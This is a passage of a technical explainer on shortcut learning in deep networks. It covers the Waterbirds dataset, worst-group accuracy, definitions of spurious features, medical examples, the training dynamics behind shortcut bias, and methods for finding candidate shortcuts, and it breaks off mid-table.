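# Spurious features in deep models: how to test reliance on them and how to reduce or control it

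## What it means for a model to rely on a spurious feature

A neural network that classifies images is trained by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels on example images. The labels give the right answers but don't specify which properties of the image should determine them. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can get most cows right by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that do roughly this and then fail on a cow at the beach. Grass is a *spurious feature* here because it correlates with the label in the training data, but the task is not about grass. A *core feature* is a property that should decide the task, such as the shape of the animal. A model that uses a spurious feature has learned a *shortcut*. Researchers try to detect shortcuts and repair the models that use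 them, and much of the difficulty is in telling whether a repair worked.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a small dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) and built so that the spurious feature could be controlled. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, so the bird's appearance is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Each image combines a bird cut out of a photograph in CUB, a collection with species labels and outlines, with a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The background shows either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set,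 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background and 5% have the wrong one.

A *group* is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. Its training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 (Sagawa et al.). *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts for all four groups.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the background |
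|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% |

The classifier in the last column answers "waterbird" whenever it sees water and "landbird" whenever it sees land. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images right and 184 + 56 = 240 wrong, which is an accuracy of 95.0%, without any information about the bird. (Answering "landbird" every time would already score 76.8%.)

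For this reason, papers on the subject report *worst-group accuracy* (WGA), the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background-only classifier has a WGA of 0%. Average accuracy is a poor guide, and a reporting convention makes it even less informative on Waterbirds. The test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background-only classifier would get half of the test images right. But Sagawa and colleagues compute the average by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training set, which would give this classifier 95% again.

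Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), chooses the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ). Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, which reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% WGA. If the worst group was also the smallest, it made up 1.2% of the average, so its 40% error rate lowered the average by less than half a point. The problem was not visible in the training data either, because the network had fitted the training images in every group, including the exceptions. They stopped another ERM run after a single pass over the data, and it reached 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% WGA. That is close to the background-only rule, which suggests that the network picks up the background early but does not explain why ERM favours such features.

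The 95% in the recipe is the probability of a matching background given the bird. A classifier that uses the background to predict the bird depends on the reverse probability, *predictivity*, which is the probability that the label is the one associated with a given value of the spurious feature. Predictivity is 3,498 / 3,554 = 98.4% on land backgrounds and 1,057 / 1,241 = 85.2% on water backgrounds. Although the 95% applies to both kinds of bird, the background is a more reliable shortcut on land than on water because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

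*AIM* (2025), a paper on self-supervised masking of images, describes two common versions of Waterbirds, one with a 95% match and one with a 100% match. In the 100% version, the spurious feature agrees with the label in every training example, which is called *perfect confounding*, and two of the four groups are empty. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made their own perfectly confounded version, with 2,066 training birds, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They point out that the training labels then give no basis for preferring the bird to the background, since a rule based on either one can fit the data perfectly. Methods that give extra weight to the exceptions can't help because there are no exceptions, so anything that steers the model towards the bird has to come from a source other than the labels.

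### Correlation, encoding and reliance

When people say that a model "has" a spurious feature, such as an image's background, they may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence. The background *correlates* with the label if the two are statistically associated in the data, which can be checked by counting examples. The model *encodes* the background if its internal activations carry information about it, whether or not the output uses that information. The model *relies* on the background to the extent that its output changes when the background changes and everything else stays fixed.

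A model can encode a feature without relying on it. To see how, we can split the network at some layer, as Fel and colleagues do. The layers below the split form the *encoder*, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x), called the *representation*. The layers above form the *readout*, which turns z into an output score s(z). In a greatly simplified example, z has only two entries, z₁ for the bird's appearance and z₂ for the background. Each entry is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird".

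| Readout | Score, waterbird on water | Score, waterbird on land | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = z₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s = z₁ + 0.5 z₂ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| s = z₁ + 2 z₂ | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The representation z is the same in every row, and a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained to read a feature from a model's activations, would recover the background from it perfectly. Yet the model with s = z₁ does not use the background, while the model with s = z₁ + 2z₂ labels every bird by it. WGA is an indirect measure of reliance and can err in either direction. In the middle row, the score depends on the background, but never by enough to change the sign, so accuracy is 100% in all four groups and WGA does not reveal the dependence. WGA can also be low for reasons that have little to do with the background, such as a group's birds being hard to recognise.

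The score of a linear readout s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b ignores the background if and only if ⟨w, v⟩ = 0, where v is the direction along which z moves when the background changes. Fel and colleagues prove that the measures of reliance they consider are all zero under exactly this condition. Real cases are harder because deep readouts are not linear, a feature need not keep to one direction, and we first have to estimate v.

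A model can rely on a feature only if it encodes that feature, because the readout receives only z. But it can keep relying on the feature after the correlation with the class is gone. On the Waterbirds test set, the background is uninformative about the class, but a model that learned to use the background still uses it, which causes the errors. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may represent an applicant's gender, and an outside reader can also find the gender in the résumé, but neither fact shows whether the score would change if only the gender were different.

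### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Most people now build a classifier by *fine-tuning*, which means taking a network already trained on a large general dataset and continuing to train it on their own task. If they freeze the encoder and train only the readout, they can change what the model relies on but not what its representation encodes. Training the whole network can change both.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to change the inner layers. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains a correction to it:

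W′ = W + BAᵀ

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and A has n rows, and both have only r columns, where r (the *rank*) is a small number that the user picks. For a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 with r = 8, the adapter has 16,384 trainable numbers against the 1,048,576 in W, or 1.6%. (Implementations usually multiply BAᵀ by a fixed constant too.)

When r = 1, A and B are single columns a and b, and the layer computes W′x = Wx + b(aᵀx). The adapter measures how far the input x points along a and adds that multiple of b to the output. With rank r it can do this for at most r directions, so a low rank limits how many new dependencies an adapter can add in one layer. It is much less clear that a low rank limits *which* dependencies it can add, because one column is enough to pick up the background if the background lies along a single direction.

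### What makes a feature spurious

Nobody objects to calling the background of a Waterbirds image spurious, since Sagawa and colleagues pasted it there. Outside such constructions the word is contested. In statistics a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, the product of chance or of some common cause. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 of them, or 4%, rested on causality. The most common reason for objecting to a correlation, in 44% of the papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. Another 36% objected that it was irrelevant to the task, 28% that it was harmful and 18% that a human would not use it. (Many papers gave more than one reason.)

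Under a distributional definition, a correlation is spurious if it changes between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts similarly, as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. One can test whether a correlation meets this definition, but only after choosing the other data. Bell and Wang observe that papers rarely specify the relevant distributions, and that if one allowed all possible distributions, every correlation would fail on some of them and so count as spurious. The definition also misses stable correlations that still cause errors. Online abuse does target minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxic comments. Bell and Wang call that correlation true and stable, but a filter that uses it will still penalise innocent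 mentions.

A causal definition works on single examples. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write x(a) for the input as it would have been had some feature taken the value a, with all else fixed. (The letters differ in their paper.) A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to the feature if

f(x(a)) = f(x(a′)) for all values a and a′.

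This is the condition of zero reliance, with the change made in the world that produces the input. An ordinary dataset contains each bird once, against one background, so nobody can check the equation directly. Veitch and colleagues derive weaker, checkable conditions that depend on the direction of causation between label and input. When the label causes the input, as a reviewer's rating of a film causes the text of the review, an invariant predictor's outputs must have the same distribution for every value of the feature *among examples with the same label*. Waterbirds seems to fit this pattern, because the bird's type comes before the composite picture. An invariant classifier should then be equally accurate on waterbirds over land and waterbirds over water. A gap between those groups is evidence against invariance, but equal accuracy does not prove invariance, as the middle row of the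 toy table shows.

When the input causes the label, the condition can be different. For example, readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it. If an outside factor, such as product type, affects both the tone of reviews and the votes, then an invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of tone across all reviews, rather than within each label. Veitch and colleagues warn that a training penalty based on the wrong condition may fail to produce invariance or may throw away useful information. They also connect their definition to the distributional one. Under assumptions about the causal structure, the best invariant predictor on the training data remains the best invariant predictor on any data with the same structure and label frequencies, however much the spurious association shifts.

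The analyst has to decide which dependences are spurious, since this mathematics does not identify them. Veitch and colleagues call this a "problem-specific judgement". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from researchers in Darmstadt, builds the judgement into its definition. One first specifies a task and the set of input features relevant to solving it in the intended way, and any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious. For example, the background is spurious when the task is to classify birds by their characteristics, but relevant when the task is to classify the birds in the same images by habitat, in which case the bird's shape is spurious. The definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation, so a feature that predicts the label perfectly can still be spurious; otherwise, the idea of perfect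 confounding would make little sense.

The same survey separates correlations that exist in the world from correlations that sampling creates. Waterbirds spend their time near water, so a larger, more representative sample would still show that correlation. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how the images were collected, and better sampling would remove the correlation.

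Whether a feature is spurious seems to depend on purpose, since the distributional definition needs someone to say which future data matter and the causal one needs someone to name the feature. But once someone has named a feature, such as the background, whether a particular model's output changes with it is an empirical question.

### Cases from medicine

Medical models supply some of the best-documented cases, and the evidence for reliance in them is of uneven quality.

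Doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe, using photographs of the same 130 lesions, 107 of them benign, with and without the ink. With the ink, specificity, the share of benign lesions correctly identified as benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the ink out of the marked images raised specificity to 97.2%. Because the lesions were the same, this is close to a direct measurement of reliance on the ink. The reason for this reliance is less certain, but the study suggests that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images.

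Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a research model that read chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking the pooled images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A model trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

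Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of images from the two sites. This shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model encoded or used it. They got more direct evidence of use by training models on datasets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. A model trained with a roughly tenfold difference in prevalence did better than one trained on balanced data when tested on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is what one would expect from a model that had learned to recognise the hospital, although they acknowledge that they could not fully assess what other site-specific factors contributed.

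The third case is a widely used model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, supplies it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out scores from after the first sign that clinicians were acting, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. The model is a penalised logistic regression, so shortcuts of this sort are not limited to deep networks.

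Kamran and colleagues changed the time window, not the orders themselves, so the model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour is inferred. Records also hold less data early in a stay, which could be another explanation. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspects some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. A hospital could reasonably use blood-culture orders to count last year's sepsis cases from its records. But the same orders are spurious for a warning meant to reach doctors before they suspect sepsis, much as a chest drain is spurious for an X-ray model meant to find untreated collapsed lungs.

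## Why training favours some features over others

After a single training pass over Waterbirds, a network labelled birds almost entirely by their background. Predictivity does not explain this, because the bird's species gives the right label for every training image, while the background does so for only 95% of them.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain such cases with a second property, *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. They built artificial datasets to vary the two properties separately. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They multiply each number by an amplitude and write it into a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. A larger amplitude makes the feature more available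 without changing how well it predicts the label.

Some use of a shortcut can be statistically justified, so *shortcut bias* measures a model's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the optimal classifier. When the shortcut and the other feature both had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. When the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85 but its amplitude was 64 times as large as the other feature's, networks still relied on it more than the optimal classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper networks.

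A ratio of 64 is extreme, but a much smaller one was enough in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and made the shortcut shape larger. At an availability ratio of 4, ResNet-18 favoured the shortcut even when it was the less predictive feature. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. A feature's size in the image is therefore a useful warning sign, and one can check it before training.

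### A calculation with two features

Logistic regression is simple enough to show how availability acts during training. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core input always equals y. The spurious input is 3y in 95% of examples and −3y in the other 5%, so it is less reliable but has three times the amplitude. The model's score, or *logit*, is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is the core input and x₂ the spurious one. The loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to the average of q·y·x, where q = 1/(1 + e^(ys)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so q is ½ for every example:

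- core weight: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- spurious weight: ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

A feature contributes its weight times its amplitude to the logit. The core feature's contribution therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 and the spurious feature's at 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, which is 3² × 0.9 = 8.1 times as fast. The amplitude is squared because it scales both the gradient and the input that the weight multiplies, while the 5% of exceptions reduce the spurious feature's growth rate by only 10%.

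When the core and spurious features conflict in an example, the score for the correct label is the core feature's contribution minus the spurious feature's. The table shows how this score changes during training at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Correct-label score, conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | −1.4 |
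| 500 | 0.7 | 2.4 | −1.7 |
| 2,500 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

From the first step, the model gets every conflicting example wrong and every other example right. Average accuracy stays at 95% and worst-group accuracy at 0% for about 2,300 steps. The model would have classified every example correctly after one step if it had been given only the core feature.

### When further training corrects the shortcut

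The model eventually classifies the conflicting examples correctly, because their q stays large when the other examples are nearly fitted, and their effect on the weights then outweighs their small number. The spurious contribution settles near ½ ln 19 ≈ 1.5 and matters less only because the core contribution keeps growing. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that in such tasks the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core one shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. In the example, the ratio is still about a quarter after 100,000 steps.

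Hermann and colleagues likewise found little shortcut bias in trained linear models, so the calculation mainly describes an early stage of training. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias that remained at the end of training. Their theory for very wide two-layer networks predicts the same difference between linear and nonlinear networks, although it assumes little noise and approximates the network's behaviour with a quadratic function.

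Linear models can also keep a shortcut permanently. The simplest case is perfect confounding. If the example above had no exceptions, both weights would receive the same q throughout training, and the spurious contribution would stay at nine times the core one.

A model can rely on a spurious feature even when the core feature is perfectly predictive, if the core feature is awkward to use, as the shape of a real object is. With enough time, gradient descent on separable data approaches the *max-margin* classifier, which separates all the examples by a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on images of handwritten digits that the required weights grow with the number of examples. Fitting every example through the core feature therefore takes larger weights than using the spurious feature for the majority and the core feature for the few exceptions.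 As a result, the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature, and more training doesn't remove that reliance. They call this a *geometric skew*.

They also isolated the slower, statistical effect. They took a balanced set of images and copied the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority examples ten to one. Copying examples does not change the max-margin solution, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

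Variation within groups is another reason for a shortcut to persist. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Suppose the cluster centres lie at distance 1 from the origin, in perpendicular directions. Under squared-error training, the final weight on the direction of a cluster with share π of the data has size

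π / (σ² + π),

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. With no variance, every cluster gets a weight of 1, whatever its size. With σ² = 0.1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets 0.83 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.20. An analysis that assumes tight clusters will miss this effect.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

An older explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions first. If a rule based on the background is simpler than one based on the bird, the network learns the background rule, which fits most of the data.

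In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested how a feature's complexity affects learning, using features whose complexity they could set exactly. The parity of a set of bits, each +1 or −1, is their product, and it gets much harder to learn as the set grows. They made the core feature a parity of ten bits and the spurious feature a parity of four, and the two agreed in 90% of examples. The network learned the four-bit parity first. Separate units later learned the core feature, but the units for the spurious one remained.

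They also calculated how much learning the spurious feature slows learning of the core one. Once the network makes the best possible use of a spurious feature that agrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples, the gradient on the core feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would otherwise be, or 19% for λ = 0.95. The slowdown persisted even when the spurious feature was nearly as complex as the core one.

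Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, since Nagarajan and colleagues found that models learned shortcuts even in tasks where a linear classifier using only the core feature separates the classes perfectly. Qiu and colleagues point out that papers also define simplicity differently, some by the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary and others by the noise on a feature. The simpler feature is also not always learned first. When Qiu and colleagues used functions that a network can learn piece by piece, the network learned the core and spurious features at the same time. This is a problem for repair methods that use an early model's mistakes to find exceptions to the spurious correlation.

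In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *gradient starvation*, which attributes this preference to the loss. As Hermann and colleagues summarise it, a model trained to minimise cross-entropy (the loss used above) can learn some predictive features and miss others. In the calculation above, once the spurious feature fits an example, q falls towards zero and the example stops pushing the core weight up. The factor of 4λ(1 − λ) measures how severe this is, and it reaches zero at λ = 1.

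Hermann and colleagues object that the theory's measure of a feature's strength mixes predictivity with availability. The theory's proposed remedy is a penalty on the squared size of the output, which stops the model from growing ever more confident. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that, as this penalty gets stronger, the balance between features approaches that of squared-error training, which has a shortcut bias of its own, as the cluster example shows. Starvation is therefore not the only cause of shortcut bias, although the penalty may still help in particular cases.

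### Cues that are reliable early in training

If early gradients matter this much, the order in which a network sees its data might matter too. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In an early training phase, they laid a texture over each photograph and set the probability that it matched the object's class, with 10% being chance. They then fine-tuned the networks on shortcut-rich data and tested them on images that paired each object with the texture of a different class.

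| Texture match in early training | Correct object, before fine-tuning | Correct object, after one epoch | Texture's class, before fine-tuning | Texture's class, after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 55.8% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 99.4% |
| 100%, degraded images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |

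The more reliable the texture was early on, the more the networks used it. Degrading the images did not help, because a blurred texture that always matches the class still predicts it perfectly. A separate test on fixed, pretrained networks showed the same effect without the low accuracies in the table. Two classifiers trained on the same vision transformer's features had almost equal accuracy on matched images, 89.4% and 89.1%. On conflicting images, the one trained with a 50% texture match scored 72.5%, and the one trained on degraded images with a 100% match scored 3.7%.

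One epoch (a single pass over the data) of shortcut-rich fine-tuning removed most of the benefit of a clean start, and after 48 epochs every network followed the texture every time. Park and colleagues never tried clean training after a texture-biased start, so their results don't show whether a bad start does lasting harm.

### Where in the network a shortcut forms

If one layer held the shortcut, one could retrain or freeze just that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer by building hybrid networks. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean data and the rest on skewed data, in parallel, so that the blocks could adapt to one another. They then measured each hybrid's error on clean test images.

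Their two measures use different swaps. *Encoding* is how much of the added error disappears when a set of blocks comes from the clean network and the rest train on skewed data. *Forgetting* is how much of the added error remains when a set of blocks comes from the skewed network and the rest train on clean data.

For ResNet-18 on a version of Waterbirds in which the skew affected 127 of every 128 images, skewed training raised the error from 2.1% to 18.2%. As blocks were added to the set one at a time from the input end, the encoding built up gradually and was almost complete before the final linear layer. That layer added 0.4% but accounted for 67% of the forgetting. Across all the datasets and architectures in the main comparison, its share of the forgetting ranged from 67% to 88%.

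A readout trained on skewed data made almost no extra errors when the blocks below it had been trained on clean data. When the blocks had been trained on skewed data, training the readout on clean data removed about two thirds of the added error. Much of what looks like forgetting is therefore a failure to use core information that the representation still contains, which is why retraining only the last layer can work. Removing the remaining third of the error requires changing the lower blocks.

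No single block accounted for the whole effect under either measure. The idea that early blocks encode and late blocks forget is only a rough rule, because where encoding happens depends on the feature. With a watermark in the corner of the image, a small vision transformer did about 80% of its encoding in the second and third blocks. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the shortcut was the link between gender and hair colour, the fifth of the six blocks contributed about 60% in every architecture. A rule about which layers to freeze is therefore unlikely to carry over from one dataset to another.

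### Feature strength in language models

In text, where there is no pixel area to measure, a feature's availability can be estimated by training a model on data where two features always occur together, then testing it on examples where they don't. In one example, all the code in the training set had Spanish text and all the prose was English, so language and text type were perfectly confounded. The model's answers on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned to rely on language rather than text type.

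Researchers ran 1,326 such contests between 37 features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength*, like a chess rating. In contests not used to fit the strengths, the difference between two features' strengths predicted the winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes. Language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, which matters when training classifiers to detect them.

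For probes, the strengths have a simple explanation. Let Δ_A be the average activation with feature A minus the average without it, and define Δ_B in the same way. When A and B always occur together, a strongly regularised probe points roughly along Δ_A + Δ_B. Its score on a text with A but not B is then proportional to

‖Δ_A‖² − ‖Δ_B‖²,

so the feature that moves the activations further wins. The squares have the same origin as the 3² in the logistic regression.

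Fine-tuning followed this rule much less closely, and its ranking of the features agreed only moderately with the probes' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.63), so a probe does not reliably predict which shortcut a fine-tuned model will learn. Giving each feature a single strength score also fails for some pairs. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same label to nearly every text. For a few other pairs, the feature the model learned depended on which values occurred together. For example, a model trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when the researchers swapped the pairing, it learned confidence. AI tools wrote most of the code for these experiments. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, though they were about 80% confident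 in the overall picture.

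## Finding candidate shortcuts in the data and the model

Before testing whether a model relies on a feature, someone has to identify the feature. This is easy for Waterbirds, because Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset so that the background correlates with the type of bird. The developer of an X-ray classifier has to work out which features the model might rely on, such as chest drains or hospital markers. The procedures for finding candidates that take the least work use only the data. Those that take more work use the trained model's mistakes, explanations of its outputs, or its internal activations.

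### Counting associations in the data

In text, one can count how often each token (a word or a piece of one) occurs with each label. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, name leftover markup, templated prompts and metadata as real sources of tokens that go with one label. A simple screen is the *conditional entropy* of the label y among the texts that contain a token:

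H(y | token) = −Σ p(y | token) log₂ p(y | token), summed over the labels.

With two labels, the label's entropy among texts containing the token is 0 bits if the token always occurs with the same label and 1 bit if both labels are equally likely. *Mutual information* also depends on how common the token is. It is I(y; t) = H(y) − H(y | t), where t records whether the token is present and H(y | t) averages the label's entropy over texts with and without the token.

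Suppose we have 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, so that H(y) is 1 bit.

| Token | Reviews containing it | Positive reviews among these | Entropy when present (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover line-break tag | 40 | 38 | 0.29 | 0.030 |
| "superb" | 40 | 38 | 0.29 | 0.030 |
| "story" | 500 | 300 | 0.97 | 0.029 |
| A rare surname | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.003 |

The surname ranks at the top by conditional entropy but at the bottom by mutual information. Its three occurrences are weak evidence, since a token unrelated to the label would have a one-in-four chance of appearing in three reviews with the same label. Among 10,000 such tokens, about 2,500 would have zero entropy by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) derives a general bound in which the expected number of tokens that match a label by chance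 grows in proportion to the number of uninformative tokens. Models can still learn these accidental associations because they hold in the training set, and in the paper's experiments most such tokens influenced the predictions of deep models.

The first two rows are a bigger problem because the tag and "superb" have identical counts, so no statistic computed from those counts can tell them apart. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) tries to separate such words by ranking them by their association with a label and penalising frequent ones, assuming that a rare word such as a film-maker's name is more likely to be spurious. The ranking may be good enough for the paper's purpose, which is choosing words to insert into a dataset. But if used to screen for shortcuts, it would still score the tag and "superb" equally, and it would lower the score of a template phrase that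 appears in half the texts.

Annotated features in images and video have the same problem. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper about instructing models which features to use, ranked groups of features by mutual information with the label in three datasets whose features were annotated as core or spurious. Several of the top 20 groups were mostly spurious. In MM-IMDb, where the task is to predict a film's genre from its plot and poster, some features of the poster's appearance ranked above features that were mostly core. In the acted-emotion clips of CREMA-D, visual effects and surface properties ranked above tiny facial movements, which are closer to what the task is about.

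Chung and colleagues also compared how well core annotations alone and spurious annotations alone separated the labels. The two hardly differed in Jensen–Shannon divergence, and in several cases the spurious annotations did as well or better. The core annotations did modestly better by Euclidean distance. The comparison used counts of annotation tags, so it is only weak evidence of what a network could extract from the pixels.

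### Mistakes and low confidence

A model that has learned a shortcut tends to make errors where the shortcut fails. One can therefore cluster its errors by their internal representations and look for what the examples in each cluster share. A cluster of landbirds photographed over water would suggest the background as a candidate shortcut.

When a model makes few errors, its confidence can help identify candidate shortcuts. The toy classifier that gave the background half as much weight as the bird got every answer right, but its scores were closer to zero for birds on the wrong background. Sorting its answers by confidence would group those birds at the low-confidence end.

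On Waterbirds, a network stopped after one pass through the training data makes many informative errors, but a fully trained one makes no training errors, so there are none to cluster. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes several ways around this. One clusters the network's outputs from early epochs. Another strengthens the shortcut by training with a heavy penalty on large weights before clustering, but it suits only data with at most one spurious feature. Both rely on the shortcut being easier to learn than the core feature, and Qiu and colleagues found cases where the two were learned together.

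*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) describes a model that made too few training errors to reveal most of the exceptions to a shortcut. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 10,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. In 99% of them, capital letters marked a negative sentence and lower case a positive one. About 100 sentences lacked this cue, but the first-stage model made only 7 training errors, so its errors could have identified at most 7% of the exceptions. Errors on held-out data would help, provided that data contains exceptions.

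*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses gradients instead of errors. It models the gradient from each training example as a sum, gᵢ = gᵢˢ + gᵢᵀ, where the first part pushes the model towards the shortcut and the second contains everything else. The rest of the method depends on the assumption that gradients split this way.

### Attribution maps and the "Clever Hans" effect

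Researchers who explain the outputs of neural networks call models that get right answers from the wrong cues "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions. Their usual tool is an *attribution map*, which scores each pixel's contribution to the output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes such a map by passing the output score backwards through the network. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then neuron i in the layer below receives

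Rᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. For example, if two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. Maps like these showed that one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

A single relevance map can mislead, because not every image contains the shortcut. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore computes maps for the whole dataset, links similar maps in a graph, and uses the graph to position the images so that those with similar maps lie close together. A person then inspects the clusters. Maps show where the evidence lies in an image but are much less helpful for identifying which property of that region matters. For example, a colour cast over a tissue slide covers the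 same pixels as the tumour, so it is hard to tell from a map which of the two the model used. SpRAy can partly avoid this problem by using relevance scores from deeper layers, where different channels may represent different properties.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under hard conditions as part of a comparison of repair methods from research communities that seldom cite each other. Most of these methods need to know which examples contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tested only SpRAy for finding those examples, because they knew of no broadly suitable alternative apart from labelling by hand.

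They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset. Except for Follicles, each dataset had 1,000 images for training and validation, with 10 in each minority group. The spurious feature was skewed in both classes in the "symmetric" versions and in only one class in the "asymmetric" versions.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | True minority size | Size found by SpRAy | Correct among those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
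| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
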